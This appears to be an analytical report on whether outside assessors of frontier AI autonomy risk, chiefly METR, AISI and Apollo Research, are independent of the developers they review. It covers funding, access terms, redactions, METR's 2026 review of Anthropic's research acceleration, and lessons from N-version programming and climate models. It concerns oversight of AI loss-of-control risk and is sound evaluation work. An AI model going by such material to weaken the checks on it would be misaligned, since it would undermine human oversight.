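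AISI, which the British government set up in 2023, has also hired from developers. According to its website, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team. Between them, its chief scientist and a research director had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

People also move from the assessors to the developers. Daniel Ziegler, a co-author of METR's time-horizon paper, was at Anthropic by October 2025. In 2026, Anthropic offered a job to a METR researcher who was assessing the company at the time. Mother Jones reports that the researcher declined. Apollo's ties are harder to trace. Its critics mention a couple of staff who had worked at OpenAI and one who left for Google DeepMind, but they give no dates.

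In spring 2026, METR and the AI Futures Project had offices in the same Berkeley building, according to The Indian Express. METR was in a coworking space that it shared with other AI safety groups, and the AI Futures Project was one floor above. The AI Futures Project, which produced one of the published doubling times, also shares data with METR.

### Funding and free model use

METR is funded mainly by donations. It says its first large source of money was the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and it announced that funding in October 2024. Other donors include the Pew and Packard foundations, Longview Philanthropy and AISI. In August 2026, METR reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI models, on how to assess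 the risk of losing control of an AI system.

AISI is therefore both a funder of METR and a fellow assessor. The European contract could matter more in the long run, because if the AI Office adopts METR's methods, its future assessments will add less independent evidence than a new government assessor's normally would.

METR takes no money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It does get free use of the companies' models, which it calls "significant free tokens". METR lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the suppliers and says it accepts no compensation for assessing risks. The Indian Express says METR gets the tokens "in exchange for helping to test their models".

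Whether free tokens count as payment depends on how METR uses them. Tokens used to test a developer's own model are a cost of the test. But METR also uses free tokens for research and engineering, which saves it money. METR's dependence on access to unreleased models is more serious, because a donor could replace the subsidy but not the access.

### What developers let METR publish

METR's early work with developers was informal. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces a passage in which METR described piloting "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures" with Anthropic, OpenAI and others. METR wanted formal commitments on access but did not yet have them. During 2026, METR's terms with developers became more formal and, for the most part, less restrictive.

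| METR's work (2026) | What the developer could do |
|---|---|
| Pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, from February | Withdraw silently before approving the use of its information; redact or anonymise non-public information about itself; not veto the public report |
| Review of the automated-research section in Anthropic's February risk report, March to May | Veto the whole review; redact sensitive information (it redacted nothing) |
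| Assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, August to November | Redact any non-public information (it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative) |
| Employee-level access at Anthropic, from October | Redact only narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture; not veto publication |

Anthropic announced the last arrangement on 15 October, after researchers and evaluators raised concerns about developers' influence over outside reviews. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR can publicly object to a redaction it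 thinks goes too far, without revealing the redacted content.

So far METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but may publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

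The new terms make it harder for Anthropic to suppress a finding, but they don't entitle METR to continued access. Mother Jones points out that company policies still determine whether such organisations get access, while state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress are slowly shaping independent auditing.

### Incentives

Evaluators that depend on a developer for access all have the same reason to avoid offending it. METR has been unusually open about how this affects its own work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced both the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not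 solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions despite these compromises.

Each omission may be reasonable, but they all favour the developers. If other evaluators face the same pressure and make similar choices, their reports will look more reassuring than their evidence justifies, and comparing the reports won't reveal this.

The option to withdraw silently could do more damage, because it can hide an alarm. With the invented error rates from the earlier example, each clearance favours safety by 4.5 to 1 and each alarm favours danger by 8 to 1. Suppose five evaluators with independent errors test a model. Four clear it, and the developer pulls out before the fifth can publish an alarm. Readers see four clearances, which together favour safety by about 410 to 1. Including the missing alarm would reduce that to about 51 to 1. Nothing suggests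 that a company withdrew from METR's pilot for this reason, but under the pilot's terms, outsiders might never have learned of it if one had.

Funding could also push METR towards finding risk. Some of its donors support work on catastrophic risk, and they might lose interest in an evaluator that never found any. Incentives are therefore a plausible source of shared error in either direction, although METR's own account contains evidence only of pressure towards reassurance.

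### Shared assumptions

People who learned the field from the same colleagues can make the same mistake without any pressure. Mother Jones describes AI safety as a small world dominated by non-profits that mainly fear existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), and notes that many of their premises are still hotly contested. If those premises are wrong, assessors from this world may all overstate the danger, even though their dependence on developers gives them a reason to understate it.

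Some shared assumptions can be traced to a source. In September 2023 METR published the basic components of Responsible Scaling Policies, under which a developer plans stronger safeguards for when its models reach certain levels of capability. Many developers have since adopted policies built on this idea. METR and a developer can now disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold while both assume that such thresholds give enough warning. If the danger came from something the thresholds don't cover, such as large numbers of weaker agents working together, both could miss it.

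Anthropic treated the automation of AI research as an early sign that AI could automate other dangerous fields. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument. METR didn't investigate deeply because it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity, so its agreement on this point adds little to Anthropic's own judgement. A biologist with no connection to either organisation might have added more.

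Assessors also meet to discuss their work. METR helped launch the AI Evaluator Forum, which it mentions in its February 2026 progress report. Such a forum can spread mistaken beliefs as easily as good practice.

### Reading one another before concluding

Assessors exchange a lot of information before they publish. During the review of Anthropic's February report, a small METR team discussed the evidence with Anthropic staff in a joint chat channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. It had also seen Anthropic's internal review of the report. METR (2025) also interviewed key employees for its earlier review of the 2025 sabotage report.

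Through these exchanges, METR learned what Anthropic thought before forming its own view. METR still disagreed with Anthropic and concluded that the February report's evidence was inadequate. But a reviewer who reads the company's interpretation first may stop looking for others, especially where the evidence is ambiguous.

Exchanging drafts can still be worth the loss of independence, because company staff can explain what a figure means or correct a misreading before publication. If two assessors' errors have a correlation of 0.2 when they work apart and 0.8 after they compare notes, then by the averaging formula, comparing notes improves the average of their estimates only if it cuts each assessor's error variance by more than a third. Catching a few slips may not reduce the variance that much, but correcting an outsider's serious misunderstanding of the data could.

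METR already restricts the flow of information for security reasons. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. According to Clubic, the team inside Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects. This separation also lets those colleagues form their own view of Anthropic's models without hearing the team's. It does not separate the team from Anthropic, which encourages its employees to share information with the six evaluators as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

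### Conflict-of-interest rules

METR works without pay. Apollo Research takes the opposite approach, and its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation, as in larger and better-established industries, at least until the field develops other ways to fund them.

| Situation | METR | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for assessing a developer | Accepts none, but uses free tokens | Generally asks for a fair market price, and never lets it depend on the result |
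| Other money | Refuses funding from AI companies and donations from frontier developers' employees | Refuses miscellaneous grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate |
| Personal conflicts | Now requires recusal in cases like the 2026 job offer | Requires recusal for a financial interest in the organisation |
| Conflicts that remain | Promises to disclose them in its reports | Has published no disclosure rule among its norms |

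Apollo has an explicit arrangement in which the developer pays it to run tests, so it can lose a customer as well as access. METR avoids the risk of losing a customer but depends more on donors and free tokens. The rule about investments became more relevant to Apollo in January 2026, when it announced that it would become a public benefit corporation, a type of company that can have investors but commits itself to a public purpose.

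The two policies can reduce the incentive to please a developer, though neither can guarantee that the developer will grant access next time. They do much less to address shared assumptions. A researcher with no shares, job offer or pay from a developer may still have learned the field from the people who built the model. METR acknowledged in May 2026 that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and it could hardly recuse them all without losing people it needs. Apollo commits to inviting diverse views to avoid blind spots, but this aspiration would be hard to enforce.

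The policies also hardly affect information flow. Apollo shares sensitive information with as few people as practical, again for security. Its published norms don't require an evaluator to record a conclusion before reading the developer's.

### The argument over independence

Some of the harshest criticism of evaluators comes from within the AI safety movement. These critics argue that evaluators who share a culture with developers will worry about the same failures and test for the same things. Evaluators may also want their findings to look reasonable to friends at the companies, or hope to work there one day. The critics object to the whole arrangement, in which developers decide who gets access and evaluators lend them an appearance of outside scrutiny, but they don't claim that every individual with such ties is biased. They also object that outside testing leaves the public to prove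 that a model is dangerous, when developers ought to prove that it is safe. This last objection is about policy and would apply even if every assessment were accurate.

Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on the Anthropic assessment, but that redactions prevent outsiders from judging how convincing their data were. The redactions particularly frustrated critics who already doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Mother Jones considers the arrangement far from the standards of independence that bank examiners have to meet.

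By Clubic's account, Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in it and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR disclosed that none of its employees held Anthropic shares at the time of the November assessment. Operational independence is harder to claim for a team that works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's computers, with access that Anthropic controls.

Defenders of the evaluators reply that few people have the necessary expertise, and that many of them learned it at a developer. Barnes has said that METR struggles to find enough researchers despite having money. METR has around 35 staff and advertises salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard, citing Business Insider. Financial regulators recruit from banks for much the same reason. An evaluator that excluded everyone with ties to a developer might be more independent, but it would also make more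 mistakes of its own.

METR told Mother Jones that it tries to minimise professional, material and social pressure, which is why it takes no money from developers and tries to be open about the terms of its work. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that METR had "complete independence" to form its conclusions, according to ETV Bharat. His assurance carries limited weight because Anthropic was the company under review.

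Defenders also object that critics infer harm from personal connections instead of judging evaluators by what they publish. METR's May review supports this defence, because it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and Anthropic let it appear despite having the power to veto it. METR's November finding that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration of the company's research is weaker support. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and some investors may welcome faster progress.

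Critics answer that associations are still evidence, even if weak, because people can filter what they say in public more easily than they can hide where they have worked. A shared employer does make shared beliefs somewhat more likely, but it isn't enough to establish that a particular assessment is wrong, or in which direction.

No published study appears to have measured whether overlapping staff changes conclusions about AI autonomy. The documented ties between assessors justify assuming that some of their errors are correlated, but don't give a value for r.

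Such a study would be difficult because few experienced assessors lack ties of this kind, which leaves hardly anyone for comparison. The published record also doesn't show claims that an evaluator decided to leave out. Ties also come with knowledge, so if former OpenAI employees cleared models more often than other assessors did, they might be too lenient or they might understand the models better.

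## What did METR's 2026 review of Anthropic add to the company's own findings?

METR confirmed that Anthropic's benchmark scores show faster progress, attributed most of the speed-up to AI, and found that the company had understated it in public. But METR worked from Anthropic's scores and records, so an error in those would affect both organisations' conclusions.

### The main estimates

METR staff examined Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their report on 5 November. Their main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Such an index puts benchmark difficulty and model ability on one scale, chosen so that the gap between the two predicts how well each model scores. This lets researchers compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic includes internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so AECI scores aren't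 directly comparable with Epoch's.

METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's finding that scores have since risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on these benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025, according to an Associated Press story carried by NewsBreak.

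METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. It judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range extends lower than the confidence interval, which can't account for faults in the index itself.

METR estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called the number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has doubled, half of today's progress comes from the acceleration, and AI is responsible for 80% of that half, or 40% of all progress. In that case, Anthropic would still be moving 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution. METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025.

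### What each side supplied

| Part of the assessment | From Anthropic | From METR |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | – | Has progress accelerated, how much is due to AI, and what could limit it? |
| Growth rate | The index and the scores, including those of unreleased models | Comparison of growth before and after October 2025 |
| Cause | Records of computing power, headcount and algorithmic efficiency; staff polls; about 15 interviewees | Interviewing, weighing of the evidence, the 80% estimate |
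| Public report | Redactions | The text, and a statement of which findings depended on redacted material |

METR's and Anthropic's work overlapped more than the table suggests. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic employees, whom it believed to be the company's best-informed researchers on measuring acceleration. These two employees collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive to share.

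METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. But it wasn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. The information Anthropic withheld might have changed that understanding again.

### Anthropic's own figures

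Anthropic had already published its own estimates, which thezvi gives as at least 1.5 times in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR said its figure was higher than the Haiku one because it had added newer, unreleased models. Anthropic gave METR codenames for these models. According to The Indian Express, Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October. The faster trend was only a year old, so a few high scores at its end could easily make it steeper.

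METR's 1.9 therefore updates the Haiku figure of 1.7 with more data and isn't a separate measurement. The two are statistically hard to tell apart, because 1.7 lies well inside METR's interval. The Opus figure was a minimum, so it is consistent with both.

Small differences matter here because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. As Rodriguez described the wording, AI must speed up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one, just short of the threshold. Anthropic would meet the threshold if AI accounted for the whole increase. Anthropic revised the threshold in August, but any version that counts only AI's contribution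 will depend heavily on METR's least certain number.

### Other lines through the same scores

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April, it tried different starting points for the faster trend.

| Faster trend starts with | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

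The later start gives a much higher ratio because the new slope then depends on two models released two months apart. Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview and its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, with a trend line through Opus 4.6 that rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend, while Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it. Opus 4.7 was the weaker model, so its score couldn't be used to measure how fast the best models were improving. In April, then, the scores fit a single jump about as well as a lasting acceleration.

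thezvi accepts that someone who looks only at released models can still argue for one jump at Mythos and no other change, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Simple arithmetic supports him. At an earlier rate of 15 points a year, a year of growth at 1.9 times that rate leaves the latest model 13.5 points above the old trend. That is more than twice the lead of Mythos Preview, so later models must have kept pulling ahead, provided that Anthropic hasn't changed the scale. METR's report shows these models on its chart, but outsiders can't test them. The best evidence against a single jump is therefore evidence that only Anthropic could produce.

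A large increase in computing power could also have caused the jump. Todd raised this possibility for Mythos before METR's review, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, and added that Anthropic might not be able to sustain such an increase. METR had access to Anthropic's records of training compute, which outsiders did not, and was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration. METR still had to trust the records, but a company has good reason to track such a large expense carefully.

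METR warned that it might be overestimating the acceleration if Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If the old rate was 20% below normal, today's pace is only 1.5 times normal instead of 1.9. Across the industry, Epoch AI found that the best scores on its public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) became common. A baseline that includes slower years before this change will make the latest year look more exceptional. Epoch AI also found that several curves fitted the industry's scores well, so it could not determine a precise growth rate.

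METR's other reasons for caution point in both directions. The AECI favours tasks with checkable answers, on which AI may be improving unusually fast, and some of the acceleration may have nothing to do with AI. But METR also saw evidence that some growth rates had risen further in recent months and that the AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

All of these readings take the scores as given. If points at the top of the AECI scale have become easier to gain than points lower down, steady progress will look like acceleration whichever trend line an analyst fits.

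### Working up from staff productivity

Another way to estimate the acceleration is to work out how much more researchers now get done and how much that speeds up progress. This method doesn't use the AECI, but most of the available figures still come from Anthropic.

Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher effectively produces. One simple model of this general type is

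output = code^a · other work^(1 − a)

where a is the weight of coding in research. If a is one third and other work stays the same, eight times the code doubles output. If AI writes twice as many lines for the same job, only four times as much useful code remains, and output rises by a factor of 1.6. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

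Anthropic's staff gave higher estimates. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the company's figure, taken literally, would mean that Mythos helped Anthropic as much as if its technical employees could do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely. The Indian Express reports that by October, employees using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

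METR called these informal Slack polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain isn't the same as the company's. In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised an earlier staff survey and recommended finer response options. Outside Anthropic, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median worker thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR saw reasons to doubt even that estimate.

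Even if the polls were accurate, research wouldn't speed up twelvefold, because experiments also need computing power. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to L^b, where L is staff productivity and b is the weight of human work compared with computing power. The two values of b below are invented.

| Staff productivity | Pace of progress if b = 0.3 | Pace of progress if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
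| 2 times (Kwa's minimum) | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 times (Anthropic's figure for Mythos) | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 6 times (staff polls, Mythos 5) | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 times (staff polls, October) | 2.1 times | 3.5 times |

These results span slightly more than METR's whole range of 1.3 to 3. They show that a doubling is plausible, but METR couldn't have used them to determine whether the true figure was 1.4 or 2.4. The last row is also the least relevant, because a model that employees first used in the autumn had little time to help build the models METR was measuring.

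Code counts, polls and benchmark scores can all be wrong, but for different reasons, so their rough agreement is better evidence than a second trend line fitted to the AECI scores would be. Data like OpenAI's on success at real research tasks would add more, but Naam notes that Anthropic hasn't released comparable detail.

### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, but METR remained free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that many of those conclusions matched his own, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His reasons for the redactions, reproduced by ETV Bharat, were that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them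 might show other developers how to go faster.

The redactions therefore make the claim about cause harder to check than the growth rate. Anyone can look at the AECI chart and argue about the slope, but Anthropic wanted to protect the evidence on what is driving it, so readers have almost no way to tell whether AI's share of the acceleration is nearer 50% or 80%.

thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, but METR's own description is more cautious. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening, includes a warning that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it into one picture. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far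 more than would be ideal.

### Did METR reach its own view?

According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A large acceleration would be surprising, according to the report, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably to make up for both. Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe in a doubling after seeing the internal evidence, though some disagreement remained.

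METR's change of mind makes it less likely that its expectations shaped its conclusion, but doesn't make the data more reliable. An index that exaggerated recent progress would also have changed METR's mind.

METR also made a criticism that ordinary readers could not have made, because it compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version and other non-public data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL. Timing explains some of the difference between the August and November accounts. The August report covered events only up to 15 July, before Models 3 and 4 had finished training, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. But METR's criticism was about acceleration already under way at the time, so the early cut-off doesn't answer it.

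The August report contained some signs of faster progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. McCandlish broadly agreed with METR but didn't mention its criticism of the report, so his statement doesn't show whether Anthropic accepts that criticism.

### What a second reading can and can't check

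METR's growth estimate and Anthropic's share any error that comes from the index. If they share no other error, then by the averaging formula the two together are as informative as 1.6 independent estimates when the index accounts for a quarter of each one's error variance, and 1.1 when it accounts for three quarters.

The true share is probably closer to the high end. METR attributes the gap between 1.7 and 1.9 to newer models, which suggests that the two analyses hardly differ. If so, any serious remaining error is more likely to be in the index, and the second estimate doesn't help detect errors there.

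METR was much better placed to catch errors of analysis or candour than errors in the underlying scores. If Anthropic had chosen a convenient starting date for the trend, left out awkward models or confused the effect of AI with that of more computing power, someone with METR's access could have noticed. That access is less useful for detecting whether a benchmark's answers have leaked into the training data or a program has marked attempts wrongly. METR did see sample tasks, rubric answers and how much agents spent on those tasks. These could reveal a badly designed test, or newer models working with far larger budgets than older ones, but METR would have had to run the models itself to verify the scores.

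Other agreement based on Anthropic's data should be discounted in the same way. In a post that thezvi quotes, Todd extrapolated the company's figures on its internal research and projected that Claude would be leading that research by mid-2027. Research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year, which Todd said was consistent with other methods. The internal research figures measure something different from the AECI, but Anthropic collected both.

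On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish a report "in the coming weeks" with its own analysis of the pace of progress and of where the company stands against its safety policy. The report will add very little to METR's if it finds the same growth rate from the same index, but it would add much more if it released some of the evidence on causes that METR had to leave out.

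## What would make assessments independent enough to check each other?

Two assessments can check each other if each could have exposed a mistake in the other. Separate teams aren't enough, because people who never speak to one another still get the same hard cases wrong. Changing the specific thing that might be at fault helps more. For example, human times on long tasks may be inflated, which could distort the four-month doubling time. Testing for this might cost roughly $100,000 or less in testers' pay.

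### When a second method helps

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), the philosopher Jonah Schupbach proposes that a new way of obtaining a result adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier ways could not. The new method must be expected to give the same result if the favoured explanation is true and a different result if the rival is true.

His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried other pollens in case the grains' unusual shape was the cause, and powdered minerals in case the cause was a vital force in living matter. The motion persisted each time. The physicist Jean Perrin later cited such experiments as evidence that the liquid itself was moving on a scale too small to see. Many of the experiments were nearly identical and could have shared many faults, but each one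 ruled out a particular rival explanation.

A change of method can also overturn a result. Early electron micrographs of bacteria showed a bag-shaped structure called the mesosome. Biologists later found that its presence depended on how they prepared the sample, and concluded that the preparation had created it.

One rival explanation for the four-month doubling time is that METR's human times are too long for the longest tasks. Timing new people on those tasks could rule this out. AISI's new trend line through METR's horizons can't, because it would look much the same whether or not the times were wrong, and neither can running the tasks with a new scaffold.

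The criterion works less well for forecasts. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) accepts it for some experiments but argues that it often fails when theoretical models agree. If several epidemic models predict that a measure will end an outbreak, the fact that it would work can't by itself explain their agreement. The models must also be good at detecting whether it would work, just as a scale shows a person's weight only if the scale works. *What does robustness teach us in climate science* (Winsberg 2021) defends the explanatory account for climate research. Autonomy assessments contain both kinds of evidence. A test run observes an actual AI system, whereas a predicted date for automated research comes from a model of progress. Several such dates may agree only because they rest on similar assumptions.

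### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In N-version programming, several teams of software engineers write the same program separately, and the system acts on the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities worked from the same specification for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of a million test inputs, compared with about 127 expected if the failures had been independent.

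*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. The 48 programs that passed an initial screening failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Using a different company's agent helped only partly. Among pairs of programs that had both failed at least once, 65% of those from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those from different systems. The share of pairs whose failures had no tendency to coincide was 12% for the same system and 32% for different systems.

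Much of the overlap came from one geometric calculation. The specification required the programs to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them, especially when the points lie almost in a line.

Ron and colleagues then tried majority voting with every possible trio of programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for trios, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. About two thirds of the trios never failed, while the rest averaged 416 failures, almost the maximum. Voting removed nearly all the individual mistakes, but almost none of the failures caused by the common flaw when two members of a trio had it.

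Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already developed a model of such coincident errors. As *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains, its key idea is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a program fails on a given input. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that two separately written programs both fail is

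P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Suppose a tenth of the inputs are hard, and two programs each fail on a tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.01% of inputs. In this example both fail on 0.1%, ten times as many, because the same inputs are hard for both, even though neither program was copied from the other.

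Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods, A and B:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than independent ones would. In the example, two methods with entirely different hard inputs would never fail together. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* also concludes that deliberately different designs can in theory fail together less often than independent ones.

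Two autonomy assessments can check each other better if their methods have different weaknesses. A program-scored suite can misjudge work that has no checkable answer. Human graders can assess such work but may disagree with one another or tire of long transcripts. One assessment of each kind should therefore catch more errors than two program-scored suites from different organisations. Aircraft designers follow the same principle when they install instruments that estimate speed or altitude from different physical effects, which *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives as an example of "functional diversity".

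### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate scientists face the same problem because many climate models share code. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) found strong similarities between models from the same institution, between models with versions of the same atmospheric component, and between successive versions of one model. Pennell et al. estimated how much separate information 24 leading models contained about twentieth-century climate. The effective number of models was much smaller than 24, and each additional model added less new information. Some models built at different centres were also similar.

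A common rule of thumb in climate science is to use one simulation from each modelling centre. Annan and Hargreaves (2017) point out that models from different centres may share a common core, so it isn't clear which ones to count as separate. Counting one autonomy assessment per organisation has the same weakness. By that rule, the doubling times that METR, AISI and the AI Futures Project gave in early 2026 count as three separate assessments, although all three depended on METR's test results.

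Tracing ancestry gives a better count of independent assessments. According to Eos, Kuma and colleagues used the code of 167 climate models to build a genealogy, so that researchers could allow for how closely the models are related. The models fall into 12 main families. Assessors could make something similar by stating in each report where the tasks, human times, scaffold, raw results and method of analysis came from. This would take little effort, since they already know most of the answers. It would also be more useful than in climate science, where models can be compared with a century of observations, because autonomy assessors have no such record from which to estimate how often they are wrong together.

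### Changes that could expose each error

The table lists suspected errors from earlier sections, each with a change that could expose it.

| Suspected shared error | Change | Result that would point to the error |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks favour the work at which AI is improving fastest | A separate team builds tasks from a random sample of real projects | Slower growth on the new tasks than on METR's |
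| Models have trained on the tasks or close relatives | The team keeps its tasks unpublished | Lower scores than on public tasks of similar difficulty for people |
| Human times are too long for the longest tasks | New baseliners from outside METR's network, who don't know the listed times | New times fall further below the listed ones as tasks get longer |
| A scaffold or token cap hides ability | Several scaffolds and budgets on the same tasks | Scores rise sharply, especially for the newest models |
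| Success on tests doesn't carry over to company work | Field records, with outside graders | Test scores rise while the quality of real work barely changes |
| People misjudge how much AI helps them | A randomised trial | The measured speed-up differs from the reported one |
| Analysts choose a trend line after seeing the data | Forecasts registered before the results | Registered forecasts miss, though later trend lines fit well |
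| Assessors share assumptions about what is dangerous | Analysts from other disciplines review the same evidence | They reach another verdict, or ask for evidence nobody collected |

The work required is easiest to estimate for the check on human times. Barry's figures for METR's estimates and for individual timed attempts imply that, if their errors are unrelated, an estimate and an attempt at the same task will typically differ by a factor of about four. Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the estimates are too long by an average factor of two, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 31 tasks with one successful attempt each. METR's January suite happens to contain 31 tasks listed at eight hours or more.

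If those tasks averaged 16 hours, the timings would take about 500 hours and cost $25,000 to $50,000 at METR's hourly rates, before bonuses. If half of the attempts failed after a similar time, the cost would double. Researchers should report the failures, because people are more likely to finish a task that turns out to be short, so times from successful attempts alone would make the estimates look too long. Adding a set of short tasks for comparison would cost little more. METR's donors have committed far more than that, so the main difficulty is probably finding enough skilled people with two free days.

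New tasks need different source material as well as different authors. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, the agents worked separately but all read the same specification, and some of their shared failures came from an ambiguity in it. A team that began with METR's rules for a good task would probably leave out the same kinds of work as METR. Outsiders can't spot broken tasks if the tasks are unpublished, so the team could let one other assessor inspect them in confidence, and publish the tasks after retiring them.

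Changing one thing at a time helps assessors see which change affected the result. If a new team uses different tasks, testers and scaffolds and finds a doubling time of seven months, nobody will know which change mattered. When Brown changed the particles, he altered little else, so he could learn what didn't cause the motion. A completely separate study can show that something is wrong, but assessors also need single changes to find out what it is.

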